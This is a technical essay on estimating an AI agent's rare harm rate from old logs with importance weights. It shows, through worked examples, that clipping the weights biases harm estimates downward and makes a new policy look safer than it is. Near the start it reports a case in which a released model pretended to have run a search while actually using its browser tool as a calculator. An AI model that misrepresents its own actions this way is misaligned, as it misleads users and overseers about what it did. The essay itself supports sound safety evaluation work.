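# Clipped importance weights and estimates of rare harm: which way the bias runs and how to get a safe upper bound

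## Estimating a new policy's harm rate from an old policy's logs

Off-policy evaluation estimates how one policy would perform, using records that a different policy produced. A policy is any rule for choosing actions, such as which advertisement to show, what dose of a drug to give or how a chatbot should reply. Engineers use old records when trying out a new policy would be slow, expensive or dangerous. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) lists news recommendation, patient diagnosis and the automatic administration of the sedative propofol among the applications held back by such concerns. Before releasing a new model, an AI developer likewise wants to know how often it would leak a password or destroy a user's files.

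The usual method gives each record in the old policy's logs an importance weight, which measures how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to take the recorded action. Some weights are so large that a few records dominate the estimate, so evaluators tend to cap them. Capping makes the estimate more stable but biases the harm rate downward, which is the unsafe direction. Evaluators can still use the capped weights to get a safe upper bound on harm if they account for what the cap removed.

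### Why old records, when the new model exists

Very small harm rates matter because models answer so many queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model answering a million queries a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output on each, produces one harmful output a day on average.

The most direct way to measure a new model's harm rate is to run the model on realistic inputs and count the harmful replies. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They kept the opening of real ChatGPT conversations from an earlier release, had the unreleased model write the next reply, and counted misbehaviour with an automated grader. Their forecasts matched the rates after release well overall, with a correlation of 0.91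 on a log scale. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on a behaviour where the model sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the test environment and the production system.

Such a test is even harder for agents that act on the world, because an unreleased agent with access to live systems could do the damage that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses. A distinction in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), a study of ad placement on the Bing search engine, explains when imitation is enough. An evaluator can replay old inputs through a new system if every step from the system's choice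 to the measured outcome is known. This condition holds for the step where a grader reads a reply, but not when the outcome depends on whether a deleted folder mattered to its owner. In that case the evaluator has to rely on occasions when the old system did delete folders and real consequences followed, an approach that Bottou and colleagues call reweighting.

Importance weights also matter when failures are rare, even where replay works. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not turn up in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky cases more often and then correcting for the oversampling, which again uses importance weights.

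### The log and the running example

A usable log has n records, each containing a context x (the user's request and whatever else the agent could see), the action a that the agent took, the probability μ(a|x) that it would take that action, and a harm label h, which is 1 if a harmful outcome followed and 0 otherwise. The policy that produced the log is the logging policy, μ, and the policy awaiting release is the target policy, π. The evaluator can compute π(a|x), the probability that the target policy would have taken the logged action, without letting it act. The log has no harm labels for actions that the logging policy did not take. The goal is to estimate the target policy's harm rate R(π), the expected value of h if π had been choosing the actions.

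Suppose an office agent answers each request with one of three actions: reading, editing or deleting files. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the probability of each action doesn't depend on the request, so we can leave out the context.

| Action | Logging probability μ | Target probability π | Weight π/μ | Probability of harm | Share of logging harm rate | Share of target harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
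| Read | 0.9899 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.0001 | 0.000099 | 0.000094 |
| Edit | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.002 | 0.000020 | 0.000100 |
| Delete | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.000020 | 0.002000 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | | 0.000139 | 0.002194 |

The logging policy causes harm on about 14 requests in 100,000 and the target policy on about 219, sixteen times as many. Deletions account for 91% of the target policy's harm, although it deletes on only one request in a hundred. A real evaluator would know the two columns of action probabilities, and therefore the weights, but not the harm probabilities or the totals. Dividing the number of harmful records in the log by n would give roughly 0.000139, which estimates the logging policy's harm rate rather than the target policy's.

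### Reweighting the log

The importance weight of a record is the ratio in the fourth column:

w = π(a|x) / μ(a|x)

The evaluator multiplies each harm label by its weight and averages over the log, which gives the estimate (1/n) Σ wᵢhᵢ. Write p(x) for the frequency of each context and q(x,a) for the probability that action a in context x leads to harm. The expected value of a single weighted label under the logging policy is then

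E_μ[w·h] = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ μ(a|x) · [π(a|x) / μ(a|x)] · q(x,a)

= Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a|x) · q(x,a) = R(π).

The logging probability cancels, and an average of n such terms has the same expectation as one of them. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that its mean over many hypothetical logs of the same size is the target policy's harm rate. Setting h to 1 everywhere in the same two lines shows that the weights have an expected value of 1.

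In a log of 100,000 requests, the office agent would on average read files 98,990 times, edit them 1,000 times and delete them 10 times, with about 9.9, 2 and 2 harmful outcomes respectively. After weighting, these count as 9.4, 10 and 200. Their sum is 219.4, which divided by 100,000 gives an estimated harm rate of 0.002194. The two harmful deletions account for about 91% of that estimate.

The proof does not use the values of p(x) or q(x,a), so the evaluator does not need to know how requests are distributed or what makes an action harmful. It does assume that p and q stay the same when the policy changes. Bottou and colleagues therefore ask how the system would have performed if the new model had been in place when the data were collected. That question does not cover users who bring riskier requests to a more capable agent. Williams and colleagues estimate that, with a perfect test environment,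 the change in conversations between two successive releases would have put their worst GPT-5.4 forecast off by a factor of about 2.5. They warn against taking this as reassurance about a model with quite new abilities.

Cancelling μ also requires that μ is not zero. The logging policy's support, which is the set of actions it takes with positive probability, must therefore include every action the target policy might take. Suppose the old office agent had never deleted anything, and had read files on 99% of requests and edited them on the other 1%. The weighted average would then settle at 0.000194, less than a tenth of the true harm rate, however long the log. The only sign of the error would be that the weights averaged 0.99 instead of 1, because the target policy deletes with probability 0.01 and the log contains no deletions. *Finite-sample Guarantees for Winsorized Importance Sampling*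 (Orenstein, 2018) gives a slightly weaker condition, under which the logging policy has to cover only those of the target's actions whose outcome can be nonzero. An evaluator who was certain that reading files never did harm could do without records of it, but that certainty is hard to get for the actions that matter.

The logging policy must act partly at random, so that it gives some probability to every action the new policy might take. A language model already does this if it samples its words instead of always picking the most likely one. In *Double Clipping*, Lichtenberg, Buchholz and colleagues (2023) point out that in recommendation systems, a lot of randomness makes the service worse for users, while a little leaves some logging probabilities tiny and the corresponding weights huge.

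There is good evidence that reweighting works when there is enough randomness. Bottou and colleagues multiplied the thresholds that ads had to clear for a prominent position on Bing by a random factor, and gathered 22 million result pages over five weeks. They used these pages to estimate what other settings would have done, and the estimates closely matched the results from a separate slice of traffic whose thresholds really were about 18% lower. This was a favourable case because the policy change was modest and ad clicks are common, so it is stronger evidence for the identity than for its use on rare harms.

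### Clipping and trimming

Clipping lowers every weight above a threshold M to M, while trimming sets it to zero. Both leave the other weights unchanged. With M at 10, the office agent's weights of 0.95 and 5 stay the same, but its weight of 100, which belongs to a harmful deletion, becomes 10 under clipping and 0 under trimming. The deletion therefore counts a tenth as much in the clipped estimate and not at all in the trimmed one.

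*Truncated Importance Sampling* (Ionides, 2008) gives the standard analysis of the capped estimator. Ionides was working on computation rather than safety, and wanted to estimate averages over one probability distribution using samples from another that matched it badly in the tails. He replaced each weight w with the smaller of w and a threshold that grows with the sample size n, and recommended the square root of n as a good general choice. For the office agent, that rule would cap the weights on deletions at 50 in a log of 2,500 requests but leave them unchanged in a log of 100,000, where the threshold would be about 316.

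Bottou and colleagues applied the idea to logged decisions, but set large weights to zero instead of capping them. They reported consistent results with the threshold at the fifth-largest weight in the data, though they acknowledged that the theory calls for choosing the threshold before seeing the data. They called these "clipped weights", but other papers use the terms differently. Lichtenberg and colleagues call capping "clipping" and note that other authors call it "truncating" or "trimming". Lee, Lessler and Stuart (2011), in *Weight Trimming and Propensity Score Weighting*, use "trimming" for lowering large weights. *Two-stage matching-adjusted indirect comparison*, which covers comparing treatments across medical trials, uses "trimming" only for excluding subjects and calls capping "truncation". Readers have to check a method's formula, because capping keeps a harmful record with a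 large weight in the estimate, while setting its weight to zero or excluding it removes it.

Winsorizing is an older statistical term for clipping, or pulling extreme values in to a limit. Orenstein winsorizes the product of weight and outcome instead of the weight alone. When the harm label is 0 or 1, both methods give the same result, because a harmless record contributes zero and a harmful one contributes the smaller of w and M. The results would differ if the label graded severity. Ionides considered both methods and preferred to cap the weight, because capping the product tends to cut off the extreme outcomes that contribute most to the average.

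Clipping is now routine in evaluations of language-model systems. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) used deployment logs to compare ways for a health coach to choose its tools and reply style. It capped all weights at 50 and reported that at most 0.29% of them reached the cap. Clipping so few weights may well be harmless for estimating user ratings, the outcome in that study, but the low percentage is little evidence that clipping is harmless for estimating rare harm. With the office agent, the same cap would clip one record in 10,000, and every clipped record would be a deletion.

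### Low on average, and safe with stated confidence

An estimate is biased low if its expected value, the average over many possible logs, is below the true harm rate, and biased high if that average is above it. An evaluator has only one log, and even an unbiased estimate can easily fall below the true rate on it. If the office agent's target policy were run directly on 100 requests, with no weights involved, the share of harmful outcomes would be an unbiased estimate of the true rate, 0.002194. Yet about 80% of such 100-request trials would contain no harm and give an estimate of zero.

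An upper bound at confidence 1 − δ is a number computed from the data by a procedure whose result is at or above the true harm rate in at least a fraction 1 − δ of logs, whatever that rate is. After 100 requests without harm, the standard 95% upper bound is 0.0295. That is thirteen times the true rate and not much use for planning, but an evaluator who reports it is not claiming more safety than 100 requests can show. A bound may be called conservative because it has this guarantee, or only because its expected value is at least the true rate. In the second case, it may still fall below the true rate on many logs.

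Thomas and colleagues illustrate the gap between an estimate and its confidence bound on a simulated control task with 100,000 logged runs. Their weighted average put the new policy's performance at 0.191 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their 95% lower bound was 0.154. They wanted a lower bound because they were measuring reward, which is worse to overestimate than to underestimate. The reverse is true of harm, so the evaluator needs an upper bound.

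Once large weights have been clipped, an upper bound on the harm rate has to cover more than sampling error. Bottou and colleagues therefore report two intervals. The first reflects the limited number of records and narrows as more are collected. The second reflects actions that the logging policy hardly ever took. At a fixed clipping threshold, more data from the same policy does little to narrow this second interval, so they advise changing how the data is collected.

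## Whether to clip at all: what unclipped weights do to a rare-harm estimate

Unclipped weights give an unbiased estimate, but they offer little protection against understating harm. If most of the harm comes from actions that the logging policy rarely took, a typical log contains no harmful example of them, and the unclipped estimate is far too low. A few logs do contain one and give estimates that are far too high, which offsets the low estimates in the average over all logs.

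### Heavy tails and variance

A distribution has a heavy right tail if rare, very large values account for much of its average or spread. Importance weights have such a tail when the target policy often does things that the logging policy rarely did. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) gives heavy-tailed weights as a cause of imprecise estimates from an AI agent's operational logs.

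The variance of one weighted harm label is E_μ[w²h] − R(π)². The first term equals E_π[w·h], because one of the two factors of w turns an average over the log into an average over the target policy's behaviour. For the office agent, reads contribute about 0.0001 to this term, edits 0.0005 and deletions 0.2. The variance is therefore about 0.2006, nearly all of it from deletions. With 10,000 records, the standard error is √(0.2006/10,000), or 0.0045, which is twice the harm rate of 0.0022. Running the target policy directly on 10,000 requests would give a standard error of 0.0005.

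If the old agent had deleted files half as often, the deletion term would have doubled. Adding an outcome model doesn't remove this problem. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) proves that the variance of the doubly robust estimate, which combines an outcome model's predictions with a weighted correction, also grows in inverse proportion to the logging probability.

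The office agent's variance is at least finite, because its largest weight is 100. With continuous actions there may be no largest weight, and the variance can be infinite. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) gives an example in which the target is an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the draws come from an exponential distribution with mean 1/3. (The paper calls these numbers rates, but the infinite variance it reports requires them to be means.) The weight of a draw y is then e^(2y)/3. The average weight is 1, but the average squared weight is the integral of e^y/3 from zero to infinity, which diverges. Each time the size of a weight doubles, weights that large become about 2.8 times rarer while their squares become four times larger, so the rarest draws always dominate the variance. In the paper's simulation, the plain weighted average still made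 big jumps after 100,000 draws.

The weights can also have infinite variance when two controllers add normally distributed noise to their commands. According to the formula in *Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient* (2026), this happens once the target's noise variance is at least twice the logging policy's. An evaluator wouldn't see this directly in the data, because the variance computed from any log is finite, though in the exponential example it keeps growing as draws accumulate. The theory in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) allows for such cases because it does not require the weighted reward to have a finite variance.

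Large weights can also greatly widen the margin of error needed for high confidence. Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2021), in *Subgaussian and Differentiable Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, proved that for some pairs of distributions the error of the unclipped estimate is about as bad as Chebyshev's inequality allows. Under that inequality, reducing the chance that the true value falls outside the margin from 5% to 0.05% makes the margin ten times wider. For a well-behaved average, the margin would grow by a factor of about 1.6.

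Clipping the weights at M limits the variance of a weighted label to at most M times the harm rate, however badly the two policies match. Clipping the office agent's weights at 10 cuts the standard error for 10,000 records from 0.0045 to 0.0005.

### The average log and the typical log

Each record in the office agent's log has a 0.00002 chance of being a harmful deletion, so a log of 10,000 records contains 0.2 harmful deletions on average. The chance that it contains none is (1 − 0.00002)^10,000, or about 82%.

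| Harmful deletions in the log | Share of logs | Average estimate, unclipped | Average estimate, clipped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 0.000194 | 0.000194 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.0102 | 0.0012 |
| 2 or more | 2% | at least 0.0202 | at least 0.0022 |

The true harm rate is 0.002194. In the 82% of logs without a harmful deletion, the estimates average 0.000194, about eleven times too low, as they would if the old agent had never deleted anything. A single harmful deletion adds 100/10,000, or 0.01, and makes the estimate nearly five times too high. The average of the unclipped column over all logs is exactly the true rate, but hardly any individual log gives an estimate close to it.

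The two right-hand columns agree in the first row because a harmless deletion adds nothing to the estimate, whatever its weight. In 82% of logs, the estimate is the same with or without clipping at 10. In the other 18%, the unclipped estimate is usually too high.

The estimates are lopsided because weighted harm labels are never negative, so all the extreme values are on the high side. Most estimates then fall below the mean, balancing a few very large ones. *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right* (Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini, 2023) makes the same point about extreme values for rewards. More data reduces the skew, as *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (2018) showed in simulations with 10,000 repetitions, but the amount needed can be large. Even if each of the office agent's logs held 100,000 records, about 14% of the logs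 would contain no harmful deletion.

The standard error is computed from the same log, so it can also be far too small. The median 10,000-record log, ranking all possible logs by estimate, has two harmful reads and no other harm. Its estimate is 0.00019 and its computed standard error is 0.00013. Adding two standard errors gives 0.00046, about a fifth of the true rate. The real standard error is more than thirty times the computed one, because it comes almost entirely from an event that this log doesn't contain. A quarter of the logs have no harmful records, so their estimates and computed standard errors are both zero.

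Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that this weakness is general. However badly the two distributions match, the estimated variance is very likely to fall below any given tolerance by some sample size that depends only on that tolerance. Their guaranteed sample size is astronomically large, so the theorem matters more in principle than in practice, but they also give a modest example. They simulated the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin and reweighted it to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. They then estimated the average weight, which is known to be 1. Over a million draws, the estimated standard error stayed fairly small and was misleading about the actual error.

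Safety engineers have met the same problem when simulating rare failures. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) describes a failure that can happen in two ways and a sampler that concentrates on one of them. The estimate is unbiased, but it settles below the true probability and its measured error is small, as if the set of failures were smaller than it is.

A huge variance doesn't always mean that the typical estimate is bad, though. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, argue that missing a minor route to failure often doesn't hurt the estimate. In one of their tests, the simpler estimator neglected a route that accounted for at most 0.8% of the failure probability. None of 10 million draws landed on that route, and the estimator still performed about as well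 as one that covered both routes. The quality of the typical estimate depends on how much of the harm lies in the part that the log is likely to miss, which is 91% for the office agent.

### Choosing between policies

The skew can also make an evaluator pick the wrong policy. Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, call a selection method unfair if it picks the worse of two policies more often than the better one. They show that selecting policies by importance sampling can be unfair even though each estimate is unbiased.

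In one of Doroudi and colleagues' simulated tasks, an agent makes 200 moves along a row of ten positions. Moving left earns 1 point and sends the agent back to the start. Moving right earns nothing until the agent reaches the last position, where each further move right earns 10 points. The logging policy chose each direction with probability one half. Doroudi and colleagues used its logs to compare a policy that goes right 99% of the time with one that goes left 99% of the time. The rules of the task imply expected totals of about 1,730 and 198 points, respectively.

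With 1,000 logged runs, the worse policy got the higher estimate about 60% of the time. With self-normalized estimates, which divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs, this happened about 95% of the time. The two policies have the same distribution of weights, so the error can't come from one being closer to the logging policy. The difference is that the better policy earns its points in long stretches of moves to the right, which random moves seldom produce.

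A second task puts the agent, with equal probability, in a chain of 2 steps or one of 80. Action X earns a point per step in the short chain and nothing in the long one, while action Y does the reverse. The logging policy again chose at random, and each target policy takes its preferred action 99% of the time. Doroudi and colleagues report these medians over 100 simulations (they give the number of logged runs in each as 100 in one place and 1,000 in another):

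| Policy | Running the policy directly | Unclipped importance sampling | Self-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers X | 1.39 | 0.98 | 1.98 |
| Prefers Y | 39.52 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

The policy that prefers Y is about 28 times better, but the median estimate makes it look about 100 times worse. That estimate, 0.010, equals what the policy earns in the short chain, where half the runs spend two steps each with a 1% chance of a point per step. It is accurate for the short chain but leaves out the long one, much as the office agent's typical estimate is accurate for reads and edits but leaves out deletions. If the points were harmful acts, a policy that committed about 40 per run would appear to commit one per hundred runs, and the evaluator would choose it as the safer policy.

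These tasks show that an unbiased estimate can rank two very different policies in the wrong order most of the time. But they were designed to expose this problem, and their long runs make the weights far more extreme than the office agent's, so they don't measure how often real comparisons go wrong.

### How many records would be enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis give a general answer in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For two policies it is the average logarithm of the weight when the target policy chooses the actions:

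D = E_π[log w]

They proved that importance sampling needs roughly e^D records. More exactly, the logarithm of the sample size has to exceed D by more than the usual fluctuation of log w. If it falls below D by more than that fluctuation, the method fails for at least some quantities.

For the office agent,

D = 0.94·log(0.95) + 0.05·log(5) + 0.01·log(100) ≈ 0.08,

and e^0.08 is about 1.08. Taken at face value, one record would be enough. The divergence is small because the policies behave alike on most requests, and the weight of 100 enters only through its logarithm, multiplied by a probability of 0.01.

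The theorem is correct, but it bounds absolute error, which is the wrong standard for a rare harm. With 10,000 records, it guarantees that the office agent's estimate will be off by no more than 0.0048 on average, but an estimate of zero would be off by only 0.0022.

For rare events, Chatterjee and Diaconis therefore ask when the ratio of the estimate to the true value will be close to 1. The divergence that matters for this is between the target policy's harmful outcomes alone and everything in the log. For a harm rate R, it is

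D_harm = E_π[log(w/R) | h = 1],

where the average covers only the target policy's harmful outcomes. For the office agent this comes to 10.4, and e^10.4 is about 33,000 records. That number is the product of two factors. One is 1/R, or 456, the number of requests per harmful outcome when the target policy runs directly. The other is about 71, the geometric mean of the weights on the target policy's harmful outcomes. Deletions have little effect on the overall divergence because they are only 1% of the target policy's actions, but they dominate this one because they are 91% of its harm.

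The estimate only starts to work at around 33,000 records. With about 35,000, the chance that the log contains even one harmful deletion is still only one half. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, found the exact condition for the ratio to approach 1 as the problem grows: for a typical harmful outcome of the target policy, w/R must be small compared with the number of records. For a harmful deletion, w/R is 100/0.002194, or about 45,600. A log of a million records, more than twenty times that number, reduces the standard error to about 20% of the true rate.

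Beh and colleagues also show that the estimate has a real chance of being zero unless the expected number of harmful records is large, and that even a large number is not always enough. For example, a log of 100,000 requests would contain about 14 harmful records, but only two of them would be deletions.

An evaluator can compute the divergence of 0.08 from the action probabilities alone. The figure of 33,000 also depends on each action's harm rate, and a log with no harmful deletions gives little information about that rate for the action that matters most.

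## Why clipping makes a harm estimate too low

Clipping lowers the few very high estimates that bring the unclipped average up to the true harm rate, but it doesn't raise the low ones. The average therefore falls below the true rate.

### The bias, step by step

Clipping takes w − M off a weight w above M, and nothing off a smaller one. If (w − M)⁺ stands for the amount taken off, then

min(w, M) = w − (w − M)⁺.

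Multiplying both sides by the harm label and taking the expected value under the logging policy gives

E_μ[min(w, M)·h] = E_μ[w·h] − E_μ[(w − M)⁺·h].

The first term on the right is the target policy's harm rate, R(π), so the bias of the clipped estimate is

E_μ[min(w, M)·h] − R(π) = −E_μ[(w − M)⁺·h].

The amount clipped off a weight and the harm label, which is 0 or 1, are never negative, so their product has an expected value of zero or more. The bias is the negative of that expected value, so it is either zero or downward. The sample size n does not appear in the formula, so a longer log does not reduce the bias unless the evaluator also raises M.

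With M at 10, the office agent's only clipped action is deletion. Clipping takes 90 off the weight of each deletion, the old agent deletes on 0.0001 of requests, and a fifth of deletions do harm:

90 × 0.0001 × 0.2 = 0.0018.

The clipped estimate therefore averages 0.002194 − 0.0018 = 0.000394. An evaluator would expect about 39 harmful outcomes per 100,000 requests, when the true figure is 219. With a million records the standard error would be only 0.00005, so the estimate would look very precise even though the true rate was about 35 standard errors higher.

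Lichtenberg and colleagues prove a version of this formula that averages over the target policy's actions instead of the log. For harm labels it reads

bias = −E_π[(1 − M/w)⁺·h].

When an action's weight w is above the cap M, clipping removes a share 1 − M/w of its harm from the estimate. With M at 10, clipping removes 9% of the harm for a weight of 11, 90% for a weight of 100, and 99% for a weight of 1,000. Clipping therefore undercounts the harm from actions that the new policy takes much more often than the old one did, and a safety evaluation most needs to catch these increases.

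| Threshold M | Average clipped estimate | Share of the true harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000134 | 6% |
| 5 | 0.000294 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.000394 | 18% |
| 50 | 0.001194 | 54% |
| 100 or more | 0.002194 | 100% |

Clipping at a threshold of 50 affects only one record in 10,000 but lowers the harm estimate by 46%. At a threshold of 1, the new agent appears slightly safer than the old one, whose harm rate is 0.000139. The estimate is too low because a threshold of M limits each record's weight to M, so the clipped estimate on any log is at most M times the share of harmful records in that log. An evaluator who clips at 10 cannot find more than a tenfold increase over the log's harm rate, but the office agent's true increase is sixteenfold.

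### Why rare harm is a bad case

Ionides derived the general bias formula for outcomes of either sign, so it does not determine the direction of the bias. He expected the bias to be modest, because with a reasonable sampling distribution the largest weights should usually go with small outcomes. For the office agent, however, the probability of harm rises with the weight, and deletions have the highest of both. Real systems may well show the same pattern. Developers try to keep a deployed agent away from dangerous actions, so those actions will have large weights if a new agent takes them even occasionally.

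Ionides also gives an unbiased estimate of the bias, the average of (M − w)·h over the log, counting only records with weights above M. Subtracting this (negative) number from the clipped estimate gives exactly the unclipped estimate, with all its variance. The estimated bias is unreliable for the same reason as the unclipped estimate. It is zero in the 82% of 10,000-record logs that contain no harmful deletion, and a single harmful deletion makes it −0.009, five times the real bias.

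### Earlier proofs and a simulation

Researchers who estimate rewards have known for years that clipping biases estimates downward. Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, wanted to choose advertisements using logs that did not record the logging probabilities. They estimated those probabilities and raised any estimate below a threshold τ to τ. For a target policy that always shows the same ad in a given context, this is the same as capping the weights at 1/τ. They proved that when the probabilities are correct and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value estimate may "drastically underestimate" a policy's value, but on average never overestimates it.

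Their proof also shows that the direction of the bias can depend on how accurately the logging probabilities are estimated. Suppose an ad always earns a reward of 1 and the old policy showed it with probability 0.012, but the evaluator estimates that probability as 0.01, which is also the clipping threshold. The estimate then averages 1.2, although the true value is 1. The same error would make a harm estimate too high. If the evaluator instead overestimated the logging probability, the weights would be too small and the harm estimate could fall even further below the true value.

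Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, derive the same result for safety costs. Their method is for deciding whether a control policy trained in simulation can replace the one in use. It uses runs of the current policy, with clipped weights, to compute an upper bound on the new policy's cost. Costs are never negative, so clipping can only lower the average. They call this "the only anticonservative direction" in their statistic, and their safety guarantee assumes that no weight exceeds the clipping threshold.

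Lichtenberg and colleagues illustrated the bias in a simulation with eight actions. The target policy reversed the logging policy's order of preference, though both gave every action some probability. Each log had 300 rounds, and they repeated the experiment 100 times at a range of thresholds. At a threshold of 100, the clipped estimates behaved like unclipped ones, correct on average but widely scattered. As the threshold was lowered, the estimates became steadily less scattered and their average fell further below the true reward.

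The formula guarantees the direction of the bias, so the simulation mainly shows how bias and variance trade off. It doesn't show how large the bias might be for rare harm, because its rules give every action at least an even chance of earning the reward. Lichtenberg and colleagues then offset the bias by also raising the smallest weights.

### Why the literature calls clipping pessimistic

Lichtenberg and colleagues describe the bias from clipping as "always pessimistic" because they assume that outcomes are rewards of zero or more. Underestimating a reward is cautious, since it makes a policy look worse than it is. Hong, Kveton and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Stationary Off-Policy Optimization*, likewise describe clipping as accepting some underestimation of the reward in exchange for lower variance. When the outcome is a harm, the same underestimation makes a policy look safer than it is.

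Gabbianelli and colleagues use the word for a related method that adds a small constant to each logging probability, which also shrinks large weights. They want to choose a good policy from old data. Their method gives a lower estimated value to a policy that depends on actions that are rare in the log, so the policy is less likely to be chosen because of a few lucky records.

When the outcome is a loss of zero or more, the same shrinkage makes the estimate optimistic. Kocák, Neu and colleagues (2014) described it that way when they introduced the method in *Efficient learning by implicit exploration in bandit problems with side observations*. Neu (2015) then proved in *Explore no more* that, with high probability, the estimated total loss of an action exceeds the true total by no more than a fixed margin. Optimism suits both papers' purpose because they compare a learner's losses with those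 of the best single action, and underestimating that action's losses only holds the learner to a harder standard. An evaluator deciding whether to release a system has no such reason to underestimate harm.

A third group of papers codes costs from −1 to 0, with −1 as the best outcome. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) explain why this matters in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, where they train a policy by searching for the one with the lowest estimated cost. If costs were zero or more, a policy that avoided every action in the log would have an estimated cost of zero with no measured variance, so it would look perfect. With costs from −1 to 0, that policy's estimate is still zero, but zero is now the worst possible result. With this coding, clipping pulls the estimate up towards zero and so overstates the cost, which these papers call "risk".

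*Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues, 2024) uses the same coding and defines pessimism as putting an upper bound on risk. Its results cover any method that moves each weighted cost towards zero without passing zero, including clipping and the paper's own logarithmic smoothing.

All these results occur because clipping treats the probability it removes as if it had led to an outcome of zero. For the office agent, clipping at 10 removes 90% of the new agent's deletions, or 0.009 of its requests. Whether this makes the agent look safer or more dangerous depends on which outcome the evaluator coded as zero.

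| Coding of the outcome | True average | Average clipped at 10 | Direction of error | How the new agent looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from 0 to 1: harmful 1, harmless 0 | 0.0022 | 0.0004 | Too low | Safer than it is |
| Reward from 0 to 1: harmless 1, harmful 0 | 0.9978 | 0.9906 | Too low | More harmful than it is |
| Cost from −1 to 0: harmless −1, harmful 0 | −0.9978 | −0.9906 | Too high | More harmful than it is |
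| Penalty from −1 to 0: harmful −1, harmless 0 | −0.0022 | −0.0004 | Too high | Safer than it is |
| Mixed signs: harmless 1, harmful −10 | 0.9759 | 0.9867 | Too high in this case | Better than it is |
| Mixed signs: harmless 1, harmful −2 | 0.9934 | 0.9898 | Too low in this case | Worse than it is |

The outcomes in the third and fourth rows both lie between −1 and 0, but one estimate errs on the safe side and the other on the unsafe side. Checking the range is therefore not enough to tell whether the error is safe. If an evaluator scores each harmful outcome as −1 and each harmless one as 0, clipping understates harm as it does with ordinary harm labels, only with the sign reversed.

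Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage*, use "pessimistic" in a sense unrelated to the direction of the bias. They call capping the weights in a doubly robust estimate "pessimistic shrinkage" because the method assumes almost nothing about the quality of the outcome model. Their analysis bounds the size of the bias but doesn't determine its sign, since the weights multiply prediction errors, which can be positive or negative.

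### Adding a constant to the outcome

Suppose the evaluator adds a constant c to every harm label and then subtracts c from the clipped estimate. Without clipping, this would make no difference on average, because unclipped weights have an expected value of 1. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) relies on this when it subtracts a baseline from every reward and adds it back to the estimate, which remains unbiased.

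Clipped weights have a lower expected value, so part of the constant goes missing, and the bias becomes

−E_μ[(w − M)⁺·h] − c·E_μ[(w − M)⁺].

The second expectation is the missing mass, the part of the target policy's probability that clipping removes. For the office agent it is 90 × 0.0001 = 0.009, so the bias is −0.0018 − 0.009c.

| Constant c | Bias | Average estimate of the harm rate |
|---|---|---|
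| 1 | −0.0108 | −0.0086 |
| 0 | −0.0018 | 0.0004 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0.0022 |
| −1 | 0.0072 | 0.0094 |

Adding 1 to every harm label gives an impossible negative harm rate. Subtracting 1 gives an average estimate more than four times the true rate. For outcomes on any bounded scale, Swaminathan and Joachims recommend subtracting the largest possible value from each outcome and dividing by the width of the range, which puts every outcome between −1 and 0. For a harm label h, this gives h − 1, which leads to a safe upper bound on harm.

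Subtracting 0.2 removes the bias completely because 0.2 is the probability that a deletion does harm, so the outcomes that clipping removes then average zero. In practice, an evaluator would already need to know how dangerous the clipped actions were to choose this constant.

Adding a constant to the loss can also change how policies rank on a single log, even without clipping, because the weights in one log rarely average exactly 1. *Learning Individualized Treatment Rules with Estimated Translated Inverse Propensity Score* (2020) shows that it can change which treatment rule has the lowest estimated loss. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that shifting every reward by the same amount does not affect how self-normalized estimates compare policies. This is because they divide by the sum of the weights.

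### Scores that combine benefits and harms

Developers often want a single score that rewards useful work and penalizes damage. Clipping can bias the estimate of such a score in either direction. If s is the score of an outcome, the bias is −E_μ[(w − M)⁺·s], so the estimate is too low when the clipped actions do more good than damage on balance, and too high when they do more damage.

Suppose the office agent earns 1 point for each harmless outcome and loses k points for each harmful one. A deletion then earns 0.8 − 0.2k points on average. If k is 2, deletions earn 0.4 points each and clipping makes the new agent's score too low. If k is 10, they lose 1.2 points each and clipping makes the score too high. The bias changes direction at k = 4, where it is zero because a deletion earns 0 points on average.

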